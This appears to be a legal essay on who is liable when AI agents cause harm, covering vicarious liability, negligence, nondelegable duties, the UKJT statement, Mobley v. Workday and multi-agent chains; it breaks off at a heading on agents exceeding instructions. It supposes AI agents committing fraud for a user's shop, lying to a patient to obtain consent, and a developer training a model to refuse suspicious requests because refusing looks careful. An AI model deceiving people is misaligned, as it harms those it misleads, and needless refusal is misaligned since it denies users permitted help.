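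In another example, a user asks a model whether a mushroom is edible, and the model wrongly answers yes. If it made up the answer, a court might compare it to a negligent professional. But if it took the answer from a database that its developer had supplied, the model may have behaved reasonably. The developer would then escape vicarious liability even if it had been careless in choosing the database. A deployer could escape vicarious liability in the same way. If Air Canada had given its chatbot an outdated policy page, the chatbot might have done nothing wrong by repeating it.

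This example shows that vicarious liability cannot replace ordinary negligence, and few people would want it to. An employer that gives a careful employee false information can already be liable for its own negligence. Ramakrishnan accepts that the example does not rule out using both together.

He directs his argument about incentives at that combination. A developer that wants to stop criminals from using its model for cyberattacks can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it can verify users' identities before giving them access to a version that refuses less often. Even if identity checks would work better, a developer that is also liable for the model's "negligence" has a reason to prefer the training, because a model that refuses suspicious requests looks more careful.

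In another of his examples, a user's conversation with one chatbot suggests that they are suicidal. A week later, the user gets dangerous information from a different chatbot on the same website. The second chatbot had no information about the earlier conversation, so its behavior may look reasonable. The company would be more exposed to liability if the user had gone back to the first chatbot, but the important question in both cases is whether the company should have had a system for noticing the danger.

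Deployers could face a similar temptation. A retailer might divide its refunds among five AI agents, each with too little information to be at fault. Employers can divide work among people in the same way, and the usual response is to ask whether the organization arranged the work carelessly. Ramakrishnan's example is therefore a good reason to keep negligence claims available, but a weaker reason to reject vicarious liability when a single agent plainly made a mistake.

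Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one advantage, which is that it could help some victims of purely economic loss. US negligence law mostly does not protect people against such losses when strangers cause them. If an AI agent defrauds someone to keep its user's online shop profitable, the victim may have no negligence claim even against a developer that never tested the model for dishonesty. Vicarious liability could help because fraud is an intentional tort and covers economic loss. Ramakrishnan accepts that an AI agent can act intentionally, at least in the sense of pursuing a goal. It is harder to say what it would mean for an agent to be negligent.

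### Can error rates define negligence?

Sometimes an AI system visibly considers a risk and gives it too little weight, which resembles human carelessness. At other times it produces a wrong answer, such as a mistaken diagnosis, with no reasoning that anyone can follow. Ramakrishnan thinks calling the system negligent in such cases is difficult at best and may make no sense.

One way around this is to use statistics. A court would call a system negligent if it performed worse than a suitable baseline. For example, the court might compare a diagnostic system's error rate with that of competent doctors, or a self-driving car's crash rate with that of human drivers. Ramakrishnan attributes this approach to several scholars, including Mihailis Diamantis, who published *Reasonable AI* in 2025.

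Ramakrishnan has two main objections. First, the baseline may become circular. If nearly all doctors come to rely on the same diagnostic system, their error rate will be the system's error rate, and the system can never fall below the standard. Second, there may be no suitable baseline for a general-purpose system. He imagines an AI assistant that runs a house, malfunctions and burns it down. No group of people does that job. A court could compare the assistant with other AI systems, but it would have to decide whether they should share its design, computing power, additional software or only its task.

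The circularity is probably manageable for a while, because a court could use the doctors' record from before they adopted the system. That record would become less relevant each year, and a court might eventually raise the standard. Ryan Abbott, whom Ramakrishnan also cites, has argued that once AI is safer than people and a practical substitute for them, it should set the standard of care for humans too.

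The lack of a baseline is a more serious problem for general-purpose AI agents, but deployers often use them for narrow, repetitive work, where the statistical standard is workable. A retailer, for example, can count how many refunds its staff misdirected in previous years. Utah's medical board has seen figures comparing how often doctors agreed with Doctronic's software to how often they agreed with each other.

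The statistical standard has a different defect when applied to vicarious liability, because it can make an organization liable for all of its agent's mistakes or for none of them. Suppose a retailer makes 100,000 refunds a year. Its human staff used to misdirect one in 1,000, or 100 a year, nearly always by carelessly entering the wrong account. Its AI agent misdirects one in 5,000, or 20 a year. Under vicarious liability, the retailer was responsible for each careless mistake its employees made, however good their overall record. Under the statistical standard, none of the agent's 20 mistakes is negligent because its error rate is lower than the staff's, so those customers cannot hold the retailer vicariously liable. If the agent's error rate rose slightly above the staff's, the retailer could be liable for all of its roughly 100 mistakes.

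Negligence law does not normally excuse a careless act because of a good record. A driver who has gone 30 years without an accident is still negligent when running a red light. A retailer also does not need the exemption as an incentive to choose safer software. If it had to pay for each of the agent's mistakes, it would pay for 20 a year instead of about 100, which is a good reason to switch.

Huberman's approach avoids the problem because it judges each act separately. Finding the right customer and then paying someone else is careless, whether a person or an AI system does it. Even Ramakrishnan's house fire might be judged this way. If the assistant turned on an empty oven and left it on overnight, a court could ask whether a careful housekeeper would have done that, without any statistics on housekeepers. Judging single acts is much harder when the mistake is a professional judgment.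 Competent doctors sometimes reach the wrong diagnosis despite taking proper care, and a court usually distinguishes them from careless doctors by examining how they reached it. If the AI system's reasoning is unavailable or unreliable, the court has only the wrong answer to examine.

The statistical standard therefore does not work well as a definition of an AI agent's negligence. Error rates are more useful as evidence of whether the deployer was careful. If a retailer knows that its agent makes more mistakes than its staff did, and keeps using it without extra checks, that decision would be hard to defend. A claim on this basis would be an ordinary claim that the retailer breached its own duty, and would not require treating the agent as if it had one.

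### Inferring negligence from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan would solve the problem within negligence law. If a claimant shows that an AI model clearly malfunctioned, courts should let a jury find the developer negligent without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. A clear malfunction could be behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or that violates a definite expectation of safety. Many US states already have a similar rule for defective products, and in negligence cases courts apply the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself") to the kind of accident that usually results from carelessness.

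He would also extend the duty of care to developers whose AI agents commit the equivalent of fraud. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let victims of an investment banker's fraud sue the bank for negligent supervision, even though their losses were purely economic. The bank allegedly knew or should have known from the banker's past behavior that he might commit fraud.

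Both ideas could be adapted to deployers. A deployer that had ignored earlier signs of dishonest behavior by its AI agent would be in a similar position to the bank. A patient whose AI system skipped a standard safety question could reach a jury without an expert to explain the software. Rivers came close to this reasoning when he inferred from a wrong answer that Air Canada had been careless.

The inference is less fair to a deployer than to a developer, because the malfunction may have originated in a model that the deployer didn't build and couldn't inspect. A court might want some sign that the problem lay in something the deployer controlled, such as the agent's instructions, its access to other systems or a lack of monitoring.

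A deployer could also try to rebut the inference by showing that it had tested the AI agent properly, limited what it could do and watched for mistakes. If the jury believed the deployer, the injured person would get nothing, whereas under vicarious liability the deployer would have to pay. The two approaches thus differ most over mistakes that careful supervision does not prevent, which will make up a growing share of mistakes as supervision improves.

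## Duties that cannot be delegated

A nondelegable duty can make an organization liable for a contractor's carelessness even if good supervision would not have prevented it. Courts developed these duties in cases about people. A group of English lawyers has applied them to AI. This raises the question of what carelessness means when software does the work.

### A swimming lesson in Essex

In July 2000, a ten-year-old pupil got into difficulties during a swimming lesson in Basildon, England, and suffered a serious brain injury. The lesson took place in school hours and was part of the curriculum. But neither the swimming teacher nor the lifeguard worked for Essex County Council, which was responsible for the school. Beryl Stopford, a contractor who traded as Direct Swimming Services, had supplied both, so the council was not vicariously liable for their mistakes.

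Two lower courts rejected the pupil's argument that the council had a nondelegable duty to her. In the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), which lawyers also call *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association*, five judges unanimously disagreed. Lord Sumption wrote the main judgment. Leaving aside cases about public roads and hazardous work, he identified five features of the cases in which such a duty exists:

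1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant for protection.
2. The two already had a relationship that put the claimant in the defendant's custody or care, and from which a court can infer that the defendant took on a positive duty to protect the claimant.
3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty, whether personally or through others.
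4. The defendant has delegated an integral part of the duty to a third party, who now exercises the defendant's custody or care of the claimant.
5. The third party was negligent in performing that very function, not in some side matter.

The pupil's allegations met all five conditions. The court did not decide whether anyone at the pool had been careless, and the case went back to the High Court for a judge to find the facts.

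Lord Sumption distinguished between performing a function and arranging for someone else to perform it, to keep this exception from overriding the general rule that people answer only for their own fault. The Ministry of Defence was not liable for a hospital's negligence toward soldiers and their families, because it had only arranged their treatment. A school is also not liable for a taxi driver's carelessness if its only duty was to arrange and pay for the ride.

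Lady Hale imagined three girls injured through carelessness in school swimming lessons. Amelia's parents pay for a private school, so she can rely on a contract. Belinda's school employs its own swimming teachers, so she can rely on vicarious liability. Clara's school uses a contractor, so she can rely on neither. Lady Hale thought the public might well be perplexed if one pupil could sue her school and another could not.

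### A mechanic and a process server

California's rule on brakes comes from the state Supreme Court's decision in *Maloney v. Rath* (1968). Kathleen Maloney had stopped in a left-turn lane when Ramona Rath pulled in behind her. Rath's brakes failed, and her car hit Maloney's. About three months earlier, a mechanic at Pete's Chevron Station had overhauled the brakes and installed a hydraulic hose badly, so that it rubbed against a front wheel until it burst. He had inspected the car again two weeks before the accident, after another collision.

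The court accepted that Rath had not been careless, since only a mechanic could have noticed the problem. It held her liable anyway for the mechanic's negligence. Chief Justice Roger Traynor reasoned that a car's owner gets the main benefit of using it and chooses the mechanic. The owner can also insist on a mechanic who could pay for a mistake, demand an indemnity, or insure against the risk.

Traynor refused to go further and make drivers strictly liable for brake failures. He asked who would be liable to whom if, for example, one car's brakes and another's stoplight failed at the same time. He thought only the legislature could write the detailed rules needed.

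An owner who cannot trace a repair may be unable to prove the defense that nobody who worked on the brakes was negligent. In a companion case, the California Supreme Court dealt with a badly soldered brake line, and there was no evidence of who had soldered it or when.

The loss in *Kleeman v. Rheingold* (New York Court of Appeals, 1993) was purely financial. A woman wanted to sue a doctor for malpractice. Two days before the legal deadline, her lawyer gave the papers to an agency that delivers court documents and told it to serve them immediately. The agency's process server handed them to the doctor's secretary instead of the doctor. By the time a hearing revealed the mistake, it was too late to start again, so the woman sued her lawyer and his firm.

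The court held that lawyers have a nondelegable duty to their clients to take care in serving the papers that start a lawsuit. A mistake at this stage can prevent a client's case from being heard, however good it is. Clients also reasonably assume that the lawyer, or someone under the lawyer's direction, will serve the papers. Even a client who knows that an outside agency does this work is unlikely to realize that the law firm could avoid liability because the agency is a contractor. The woman suing the firm still had to prove that the process server had been negligent and that she would have won her case against the doctor.

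Judge Joseph Bellacosa agreed that she could sue, but only because the firm might itself have been careless. He feared that the majority's rule would spread to other specialists and experts lawyers hire, and would push small firms into employing their own process servers. The majority limited its decision to clients and to the service of process. It also saw no good reason why a firm that hires outside process servers should escape a liability that a firm with in-house ones already bears.

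The rule has since spread at least a little. In a later New York case, a lawyer argued that he was not responsible for another lawyer, an independent contractor, who had failed to file a lawsuit on time. The judge cited *Kleeman* against him. A firm that leaves its filing deadlines to an AI agent could expect the same response, although a court would first have to decide whether the agent's mistake counts as negligence.

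### Which duties US law treats this way

US courts have no precise test for these duties. *Kleeman* used a common formula, under which a duty is nondelegable if it is too important to the community for the hirer to transfer. Sections 416 to 429 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a counterpart to the Restatement of Agency, cover many of the established categories. *Maloney* and *Kleeman* drew on the six sections below. The AI examples are hypothetical.

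| Section | What the hirer remains responsible for | Possible case involving an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 416 | Special precautions in work that is dangerous without them | An AI agent plans a demolition and leaves out a safety barrier |
| 422 | Keeping land and buildings reasonably safe | An AI agent closes a tenant's report of a broken stair |
| 423 | Maintaining equipment that could kill or seriously injure people | An AI agent skips a van's brake inspection |
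| 424 | Safeguards required by a statute or regulation | An AI agent marks a compulsory factory safety check as complete |
| 428 | Work done under a public franchise | An AI agent sends a city's garbage truck down a closed road |
| 429 | Services that customers reasonably believe the hirer is providing itself | An AI agent gives wrong instructions to a clinic's patient |

Most of these categories concern physical danger, so a misdirected refund would not fit them easily. Section 424 may be the simplest to apply to software. It refers to a contractor's failure to provide required safeguards, whereas section 423 refers to the contractor's negligence.

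### Deliberate wrongs in Australia

An AI agent can also do things that look deliberate, such as lying to a patient to get a consent form signed. Until recently, Australian law did not apply nondelegable duties to intentional crimes. The High Court of Australia changed this in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026), a case about a priest who sexually abused a child in 1969.

According to a K&L Gates (2026) commentary on the case, the court held that the diocese had breached a nondelegable duty to the child. Such a duty can cover intentional wrongdoing, even by someone who is not an employee. The harm must have been reasonably foreseeable, and the institution must have assumed responsibility for the child's safety. Colin Biggers & Paisley (2026) report that the court decided the case five to two. Lander & Rogers' *Non-delegable duty expanded* notes that the court overturned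 its own 2003 position in *New South Wales v Lepore* and describes the decision as a landmark for nondelegable duties generally, not just for abuse cases.

Foster (2026), in *Strict liability for abuse committed by non-employees*, describes the decision as expanding strict liability for organizations that care for children. If the same approach applied to AI agents, a claimant would not have to describe an agent's lie as a kind of carelessness. The decision does not bind English courts, but in *Woodland* Lord Sumption relied heavily on earlier Australian cases.

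### The Taskforce's analysis

In its legal statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected vicarious liability for an AI system's own actions but reached a different conclusion about nondelegable duties. Six barristers drafted the statement in consultation with a wider group of experts. They published the final version on July 7, 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

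According to Mishcon de Reya's summary of the new analysis, a party with a nondelegable duty to protect someone from a harm is likely to be liable if AI causes that harm, even if the party was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. In the Taskforce's main example, an NHS trust, which runs public hospitals, buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. Mandagere explains that diagnosis is an integral part of the care for which the trust has assumed responsibility. The other examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and the duties of those who create dangers on public roads.

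A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, connect the analysis to the five conditions in *Woodland* and note that such duties are rare. The hospital's duty is fairly well established. *Woodland* was about a school, so its remarks on hospitals were not strictly binding, but Mondaq's *Medical Law Briefing December 2021* (2021) traces similar remarks by appeal judges back to 1942.

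A nondelegable duty can make an organization liable where vicarious liability does not, because the organization itself has committed the wrong. Suppose a school replaces its pool lifeguard with cameras and an AI agent meant to sound an alarm when a child is in trouble. The agent mistakes a drowning girl for one who is diving for a toy. The school cannot be vicariously liable for the agent's mistake, but it had its own duty to ensure that someone or something watched the girl carefully, and it did not meet that duty.

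A remark by Lord Browne-Wilkinson in a 1995 case, which Lord Sumption quoted in *Woodland*, supports this reasoning. Lord Browne-Wilkinson thought a hospital could breach its duty to a patient through the carelessness of a staff member who owed that patient no separate duty. If so, the court can focus on the care the patient received, and it matters less whether whoever provided it could be sued.

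The argument is weaker in California, where courts treat nondelegable duties as a form of vicarious liability and the model jury instruction requires a breach by the person hired. A claimant there might have to identify the software's supplier as the person hired and prove that the supplier was careless.

### What counts as carelessness by software

*Woodland* requires that the third party who did the work was negligent. A swimming teacher can be negligent, but it isn't obvious how to apply this condition to an AI system. None of the law firms' accounts explains how the Taskforce would apply it.

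A court could look for carelessness by the developer, which would be close to *Maloney*, with the developer in place of the mechanic. Parliament has used a similar approach for equipment at work. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), the House of Lords held that an employer was not liable for an injury from a defective tool bought from a reputable supplier, even though the manufacturer had been careless. The Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969 reversed that result, but only where the defect is due to someone's fault.

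An AI system can make a bad mistake even if its developer was careful. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have struggled to predict how the software would fail. A patient harmed this way would then have no claim against the hospital either, although a human radiologist who made the same mistake might have been plainly negligent.

At the other extreme, a court could hold the hospital liable for any failure of the software. A&O Shearman's phrase "a fault in the tool" could mean this. But this would be strict liability, which Traynor distinguished from a nondelegable duty. In an 1883 case about a builder who damaged a shared wall, Lord Blackburn similarly said that the owner who had hired the builder had to see that the work was done with reasonable skill and care, but did not have to guarantee that no damage would occur. It is also unclear what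 would count as a failure. If a supplier accurately states that its tool misses 5% of tumors, a missed tumor does not prove that the tool is defective.

The remaining option is to compare the software's work with the care a competent person would have taken. The hospital would be liable if the software missed a tumor that any competent radiologist would have seen, but not if most of them would have missed it too. Expert witnesses could judge this from the same scan without knowing how the software reached its answer.

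The choice could have a large effect on hospitals. Suppose a hospital's radiologists read the scans of 1,000 patients with cancer and miss 100 tumors, 40 of which a competent radiologist would have spotted. The hospital then switches to software whose developer took reasonable care. The software misses 50 tumors in the next 1,000 such patients, 20 of which a competent radiologist would have spotted. In both cases, every missed tumor harms the patient.

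| Who reads the scans | Test for liability | Missed tumors for which the hospital must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Care of a competent radiologist | 40 of 100 |
| Software | Carelessness by the developer | 0 of 50 |
| Software | Care of a competent radiologist | 20 of 50 |
| Software | Any failure | 50 of 50 |

If patients had to prove that the developer was careless, the hospital could escape liability for these mistakes by replacing its staff with software. If the hospital were liable for any failure, it would pay more patients than before, even though the software had halved missed tumors. Under the competent radiologist test, each patient keeps the protection that vicarious liability provided, and the hospital saves money by making fewer mistakes.

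That test also fits Lord Sumption's answer to the complaint that nondelegable duties would burden public services. He pointed out that until fairly recently, employees had done most of the work that schools now outsource, and the authorities had been vicariously liable for them. The same is true of a hospital that replaces radiologists with software. Making the hospital liable for mistakes that a careful radiologist would have avoided restores the liability it had before, whereas making it liable for any failure would add a new burden.

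Comparing software with people is harder when the software does something that people never did, such as checking the heart rhythms of 400 patients every second. The standard may also rise. According to Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce thinks a radiologist could be negligent for not using a highly effective AI system that was available at a reasonable cost. A court might then compare the software with a radiologist who has good software, in which case more than 20 of the 50 missed tumors would count against the hospital.

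Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) shows that the issue is unsettled. The firm agrees that an NHS trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its tool was defective. But it also describes a case in which a clinician reasonably relies on a wrong answer from an AI system. The defendant will argue that nobody breached a duty, and the patient may have to consider suing the developer or supplier. That argument defeats a claim based on the clinician's own carelessness, but it does not defeat a claim that the trust had to provide a competent diagnosis, unless the court requires proof that a person was careless.

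A trust might also deny that it delegated anything, arguing that its staff merely used the software, as they would use an X-ray machine, and that *Woodland* requires delegation to a third party. The argument is reasonable when a radiologist reads every scan and the software only marks suspicious areas, but much less convincing when the software decides which patients to send home.

### Who pays in the end

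Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a trust that has to compensate a patient can seek a contribution from a developer who was at fault. If the developer was careful, as in the radiology example, the trust will normally need an indemnity clause in its contract to recover anything, and NHS Resolution already recommends including one. Traynor assumed that a driver could choose another mechanic or demand an indemnity. A small hospital that buys from one of a few large AI suppliers may not be able to do either, but it is still in a better position than the patient, who had no part in the contract.

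### Who is left out

These duties protect few of the people whom AI agents could harm. The customer who returned an armchair was not in the retailer's custody or care, and an adult shopper is not especially vulnerable. She would do better to sue for breach of contract. Lord Sumption noted that a business hired to do work normally promises that the work will be done carefully, whoever does it.

Someone with no contract has less protection. Suppose the retailer's AI agent sends a debt collector after a man who has never shopped there, and he loses a day's pay sorting it out. He has no relationship with the retailer from which a court could infer a duty to protect him. If nobody was careless, he will usually bear the loss himself. Slaughter and May write that the risk of harm arising without fault "typically lies where it falls". Similarly, the law firm in *Kleeman* owed its duty only to its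 clients, and the court left open whether a firm might be liable to others its process server had wronged.

Strangers have a better chance if the danger is physical. Maloney had no relationship with Rath before the crash, and the law on hazardous work and public roads also protects passersby. If a delivery company's AI agent skipped a brake inspection and a van failed to stop, an injured pedestrian could rely on *Maloney*, at least if the court was willing to treat the agent's mistake as negligence. But English courts are unlikely to treat AI agents as hazardous in themselves. Lord Sumption thought many decisions on hazardous work rested on arbitrary distinctions and might need re-examination. He did not consider even children's swimming lessons dangerous enough to qualify.

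## Mobley v. Workday: delegating decisions to a supplier's system

According to the Restatement's commentary, a computer program cannot be a legal agent, but the company that supplies the program can. A federal court in California accepted a version of this argument in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit about AI that screens job applicants. Workday supplies recruitment software to thousands of employers, and its AI features rate how well each applicant matches a job. These features have less freedom than an AI agent, but they do work that employers used to assign to people.

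### What Mobley claims

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its software and was rejected each time, but he did not sue those companies. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections arrived within hours, which the plaintiffs see as a sign that no person had reviewed the applications.

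The surviving claims rely on disparate impact, meaning that a practice significantly disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a screening tool recommends 300 of 600 applicants under 40 (50%) but only 120 of 400 older ones (30%). That difference is evidence of disparate impact even if the tool has no data on age. It may be relying on a proxy, such as graduation year. The plaintiffs allege that gaps in a work history can act as a proxy for illness. The defendant can still try to justify the practice, for instance as a fair test of skills needed for the job.

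Mobley's own rejections prove little because applicants' chances of getting an offer differ widely. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. If every application had the same chance of success, fewer than one in 2,000 people who applied for 100 jobs would get no offer, but the differences between applicants make that outcome more common. The case therefore depends on statistics about whole groups.

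### How a supplier became a legal agent

The federal discrimination statutes mainly regulate employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. Mobley first argued that Workday was an "employment agency", which the statutes define as a business that regularly procures workers for employers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not alleged enough facts to show this. According to the law firm Proskauer, Mobley then also argued that Workday was an "indirect employer" or the employers' agent.

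Lin allowed the agent theory to proceed in July 2024. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it the traditional hiring function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

The agent theory applies only if the software helps make the decision. Lin restated this limit in *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). If an employer used Workday's software only to sort applicants by age and then refused to interview the older ones, the software would be no different from a spreadsheet, and Workday would not be liable as the employer's agent. Mobley, by contrast, alleged that Workday's tools were "participating in the decision-making process".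 A supplier's legal risk therefore increases as its software plays a larger part in decisions.

The legal agent in this theory is Workday, Inc., not its software. A corporation is a legal person, so it can agree to act for an employer, owe duties and pay damages. The employer delegates screening to Workday, which uses software to do it, and the court treats the results as Workday's own conduct. Nobody has to argue that software can be an agent or commit a wrong, so the theory avoids the obstacle that defeats vicarious liability for an AI agent's own mistakes.

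The claimant sues the legal agent for its own conduct, so this is not vicarious liability either. Lin applied the same principle to California's employment discrimination statute in June 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday had argued that its liability depended on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that a company can be directly liable for regulated activities it carries out for an employer.

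The argument would help a plaintiff less in a negligence case, because negligence requires proof of carelessness and disparate impact does not. If the retailer in the refund example treated its AI supplier as a legal agent, the customer could sue the supplier too, but she would still have to show that it had been careless.

Another court might question whether Workday acts under its customers' control, as a legal agent must. The customers can turn Workday's AI features on or off and configure them, but did not build or train them.

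### The age claims and the fight over group treatment

In May 2025, Lin let the age claims proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 or over who used Workday's platform from September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, a person must have had an application that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened, with a result other than a recommendation to hire. Workday must also have either passed that result to the employer or rejected the person automatically.

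One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports a match such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation. She told the two sides to discuss which scores should count.

Workday objected that it does not recommend applicants, that employers can ignore or disable the tools, and that notices could go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that software can take part in a decision without making it alone, and that the definition excludes people who applied to employers that had turned the AI off. She also held that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. The plaintiffs could seek an order stopping the practice without proving that they would have been hired, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms.

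This was a preliminary ruling with a low threshold, and its only immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs notify other applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined.

Workday has since lost most of its attempts to narrow the case. In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, according to HR Dive (2026). In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately. But Workday won an important dispute over evidence in June, when a court ruling held that attorney-client privilege lets it withhold its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

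The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these statutes, had supported Mobley's agent theory. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but the order leaves more of the job of enforcing the law to them.

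In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it.

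Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair. Most applications fail at any employer, so a tool could lower older applicants' chances considerably and rejection or silence would still be the usual outcome with or without it. The missing age data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, who must eventually prove a disparity.

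Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates, or whether Workday was actually the employers' legal agent.

### What this leaves for the employers

The employers can still be liable, because the discrimination statutes apply to them directly and a legal agent's liability does not release the principal. An employer that rejects everyone with a "low" score has adopted the score as its own selection practice. Careful supervision of the supplier is not in itself a defense to a disparate impact claim, though it may help the employer discover a disparity before many applicants have lost a fair chance.

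Workday's main defense also shifts responsibility to its customers. The company told HR Dive that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". If Judge Lin accepts that defense, rejected applicants will have more reason to sue individual employers. They may soon know which employers to consider suing, because the court ordered Workday to name customers that had used its AI tools, according to People Matters.

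An employer can defend itself by showing that its recruiters ignored the scores, but it would need records of how they chose candidates. It can also check the tool without seeing the supplier's code or privileged tests, by comparing how often the tool favors its own older and younger applicants. An employer with 30 applicants a year would learn little from that comparison, but a supplier with data from thousands of customers could learn much more.

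### When AI agents appoint other AI agents

The supplier in *Mobley* is known, and its customers signed up for its service. Responsibility is harder to trace when a deployer's AI agent passes work to agents run by companies that nobody at the deployer chose.

Agency law has rules for legal agents who delegate their work to others. Suppose a retailer hires a recruitment firm as its legal agent, and the firm asks a freelance researcher to check applicants' court records. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the researcher is a subagent, meaning a person whom a legal agent appoints to do work that the agent agreed to do for its principal, here the retailer.

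The recruitment firm needs the retailer's authority to make this appointment. The retailer can give it expressly, or the firm may reasonably infer it from the nature of the job or trade practice. If the firm has authority, the researcher's actions have the same legal effect on the retailer as the firm's own would. The firm is also responsible to the retailer for the researcher's conduct. If the firm lacks authority, the researcher's actions usually don't bind the retailer unless the retailer later approves them.

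If the firm instead only recommends a researcher and the retailer does the hiring, the researcher is the retailer's own legal agent, and the firm is normally liable only for a careless recommendation. Each rule therefore depends on who made the appointment and what that person was allowed to do.

Suppose the retailer uses an AI agent to fill a warehouse job. The agent sends applicant Julia Martin's name to a vetting company's AI agent, which queries a records company's AI agent for convictions under "J. Martin". The records company's agent correctly returns a fraud conviction, which belongs to James Martin. The vetting company's agent reports a possible match, and the retailer's agent treats it as confirmed and rejects Julia. No employee at any of the companies chose this sequence of steps or saw the result.

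One answer is to ask whether the companies, rather than their software, are legal agents, as in *Mobley*. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. The retailer could therefore have a contract with the vetting company, and the vetting company with the records company. But a contract does not by itself make either company a legal agent. A company that lets any AI agent search its database for a fee has probably agreed only to sell a search.

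An AI agent's authority is also uncertain. A recruiter told to "fill this job" knows from experience whether hiring an outside researcher is normal, and can ask. An AI agent may have the same instruction and a payment account, but perhaps no one has considered whether it is allowed to hire other companies. A court could infer authority from the permissions the retailer gave the agent. That would be reasonable if the retailer had approved a list of services, but less so if the agent found the vetting company on its own.

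Even clear authority would not show who was at fault. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, law student Srinivasan argues that harm can come from the interaction between AI agents rather than from any one of them. A deployer may not know which other AI agents worked for it, and most multi-agent systems keep no adequate record of the exchanges between agents. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but Srinivasan points out that it does not settle which company in a chain is responsible.

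At every handoff, Srinivasan would require a record of which AI agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Standard identification would link each AI agent to its developer. In Julia's case, the records would show that someone's software had shortened her name and that the retailer's AI agent had ignored the word "possible". They would not show who should pay, so Srinivasan also wants legislators to set a liability rule. The options include dividing liability by fault, letting the victim collect full damages from any responsible company, or presuming that the developer of the coordinating AI agent is mainly responsible.

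The presumption would give Julia a specific company to bring a claim against, but it may be the wrong one. The retailer decided to let its AI agent reject people without a human check, and the agent's developer may not have known. Julia also knows who the retailer is, but she may never learn who developed its software.

### What contracts can and cannot change

Suppliers and deployers often agree in advance who will bear a loss. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover certain losses of the other. A liability cap limits how much one party can owe the other.

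Suppose an employer pays $2 million to settle claims over a supplier's screening tool. With a full indemnity, it can recover all of that from the supplier, if the supplier can pay. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at $150,000, the employer bears the other $1.85 million. An indemnity clause can also require the employer to cover the supplier's losses, a kind of term the AMA criticizes in hospitals' contracts.

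An employer without an indemnity may be unable to recover the money from its supplier. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that an airline liable for sex discrimination in pay had no federal right to contribution from the unions that had negotiated the pay agreements. A court might apply the same reasoning to an employer's claim against a software supplier.

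None of these clauses limits what a rejected applicant can claim, because two companies cannot sign away someone else's right to sue. If they could, every deployer and supplier would have a reason to agree that neither was liable to outsiders. An applicant can sue the employer for the full loss, and the employer cannot use its supplier's promise to pay as a defense. This may be different if the injured person has personally agreed to terms, as Doctronic's patients did.

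In a chain, each company has a separate contract with the next. Suppose Julia wins $30,000 from the retailer. The vetting company's terms cap its liability at $5,000, and the records company's terms exclude liability altogether. If those terms are enforceable, the retailer bears $25,000, the vetting company $5,000 and the records company nothing, wherever the mistake began. The companies' AI agents may have accepted these terms without any employee reading them.

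## AI agents that exceeded their instructions

The AI agents that lost Julia a job did their assigned work badly, but none of them did anything its instructions ruled out. In 2026, two incidents raised the question of who is responsible when an AI agent does something nobody authorized.

### A deleted database

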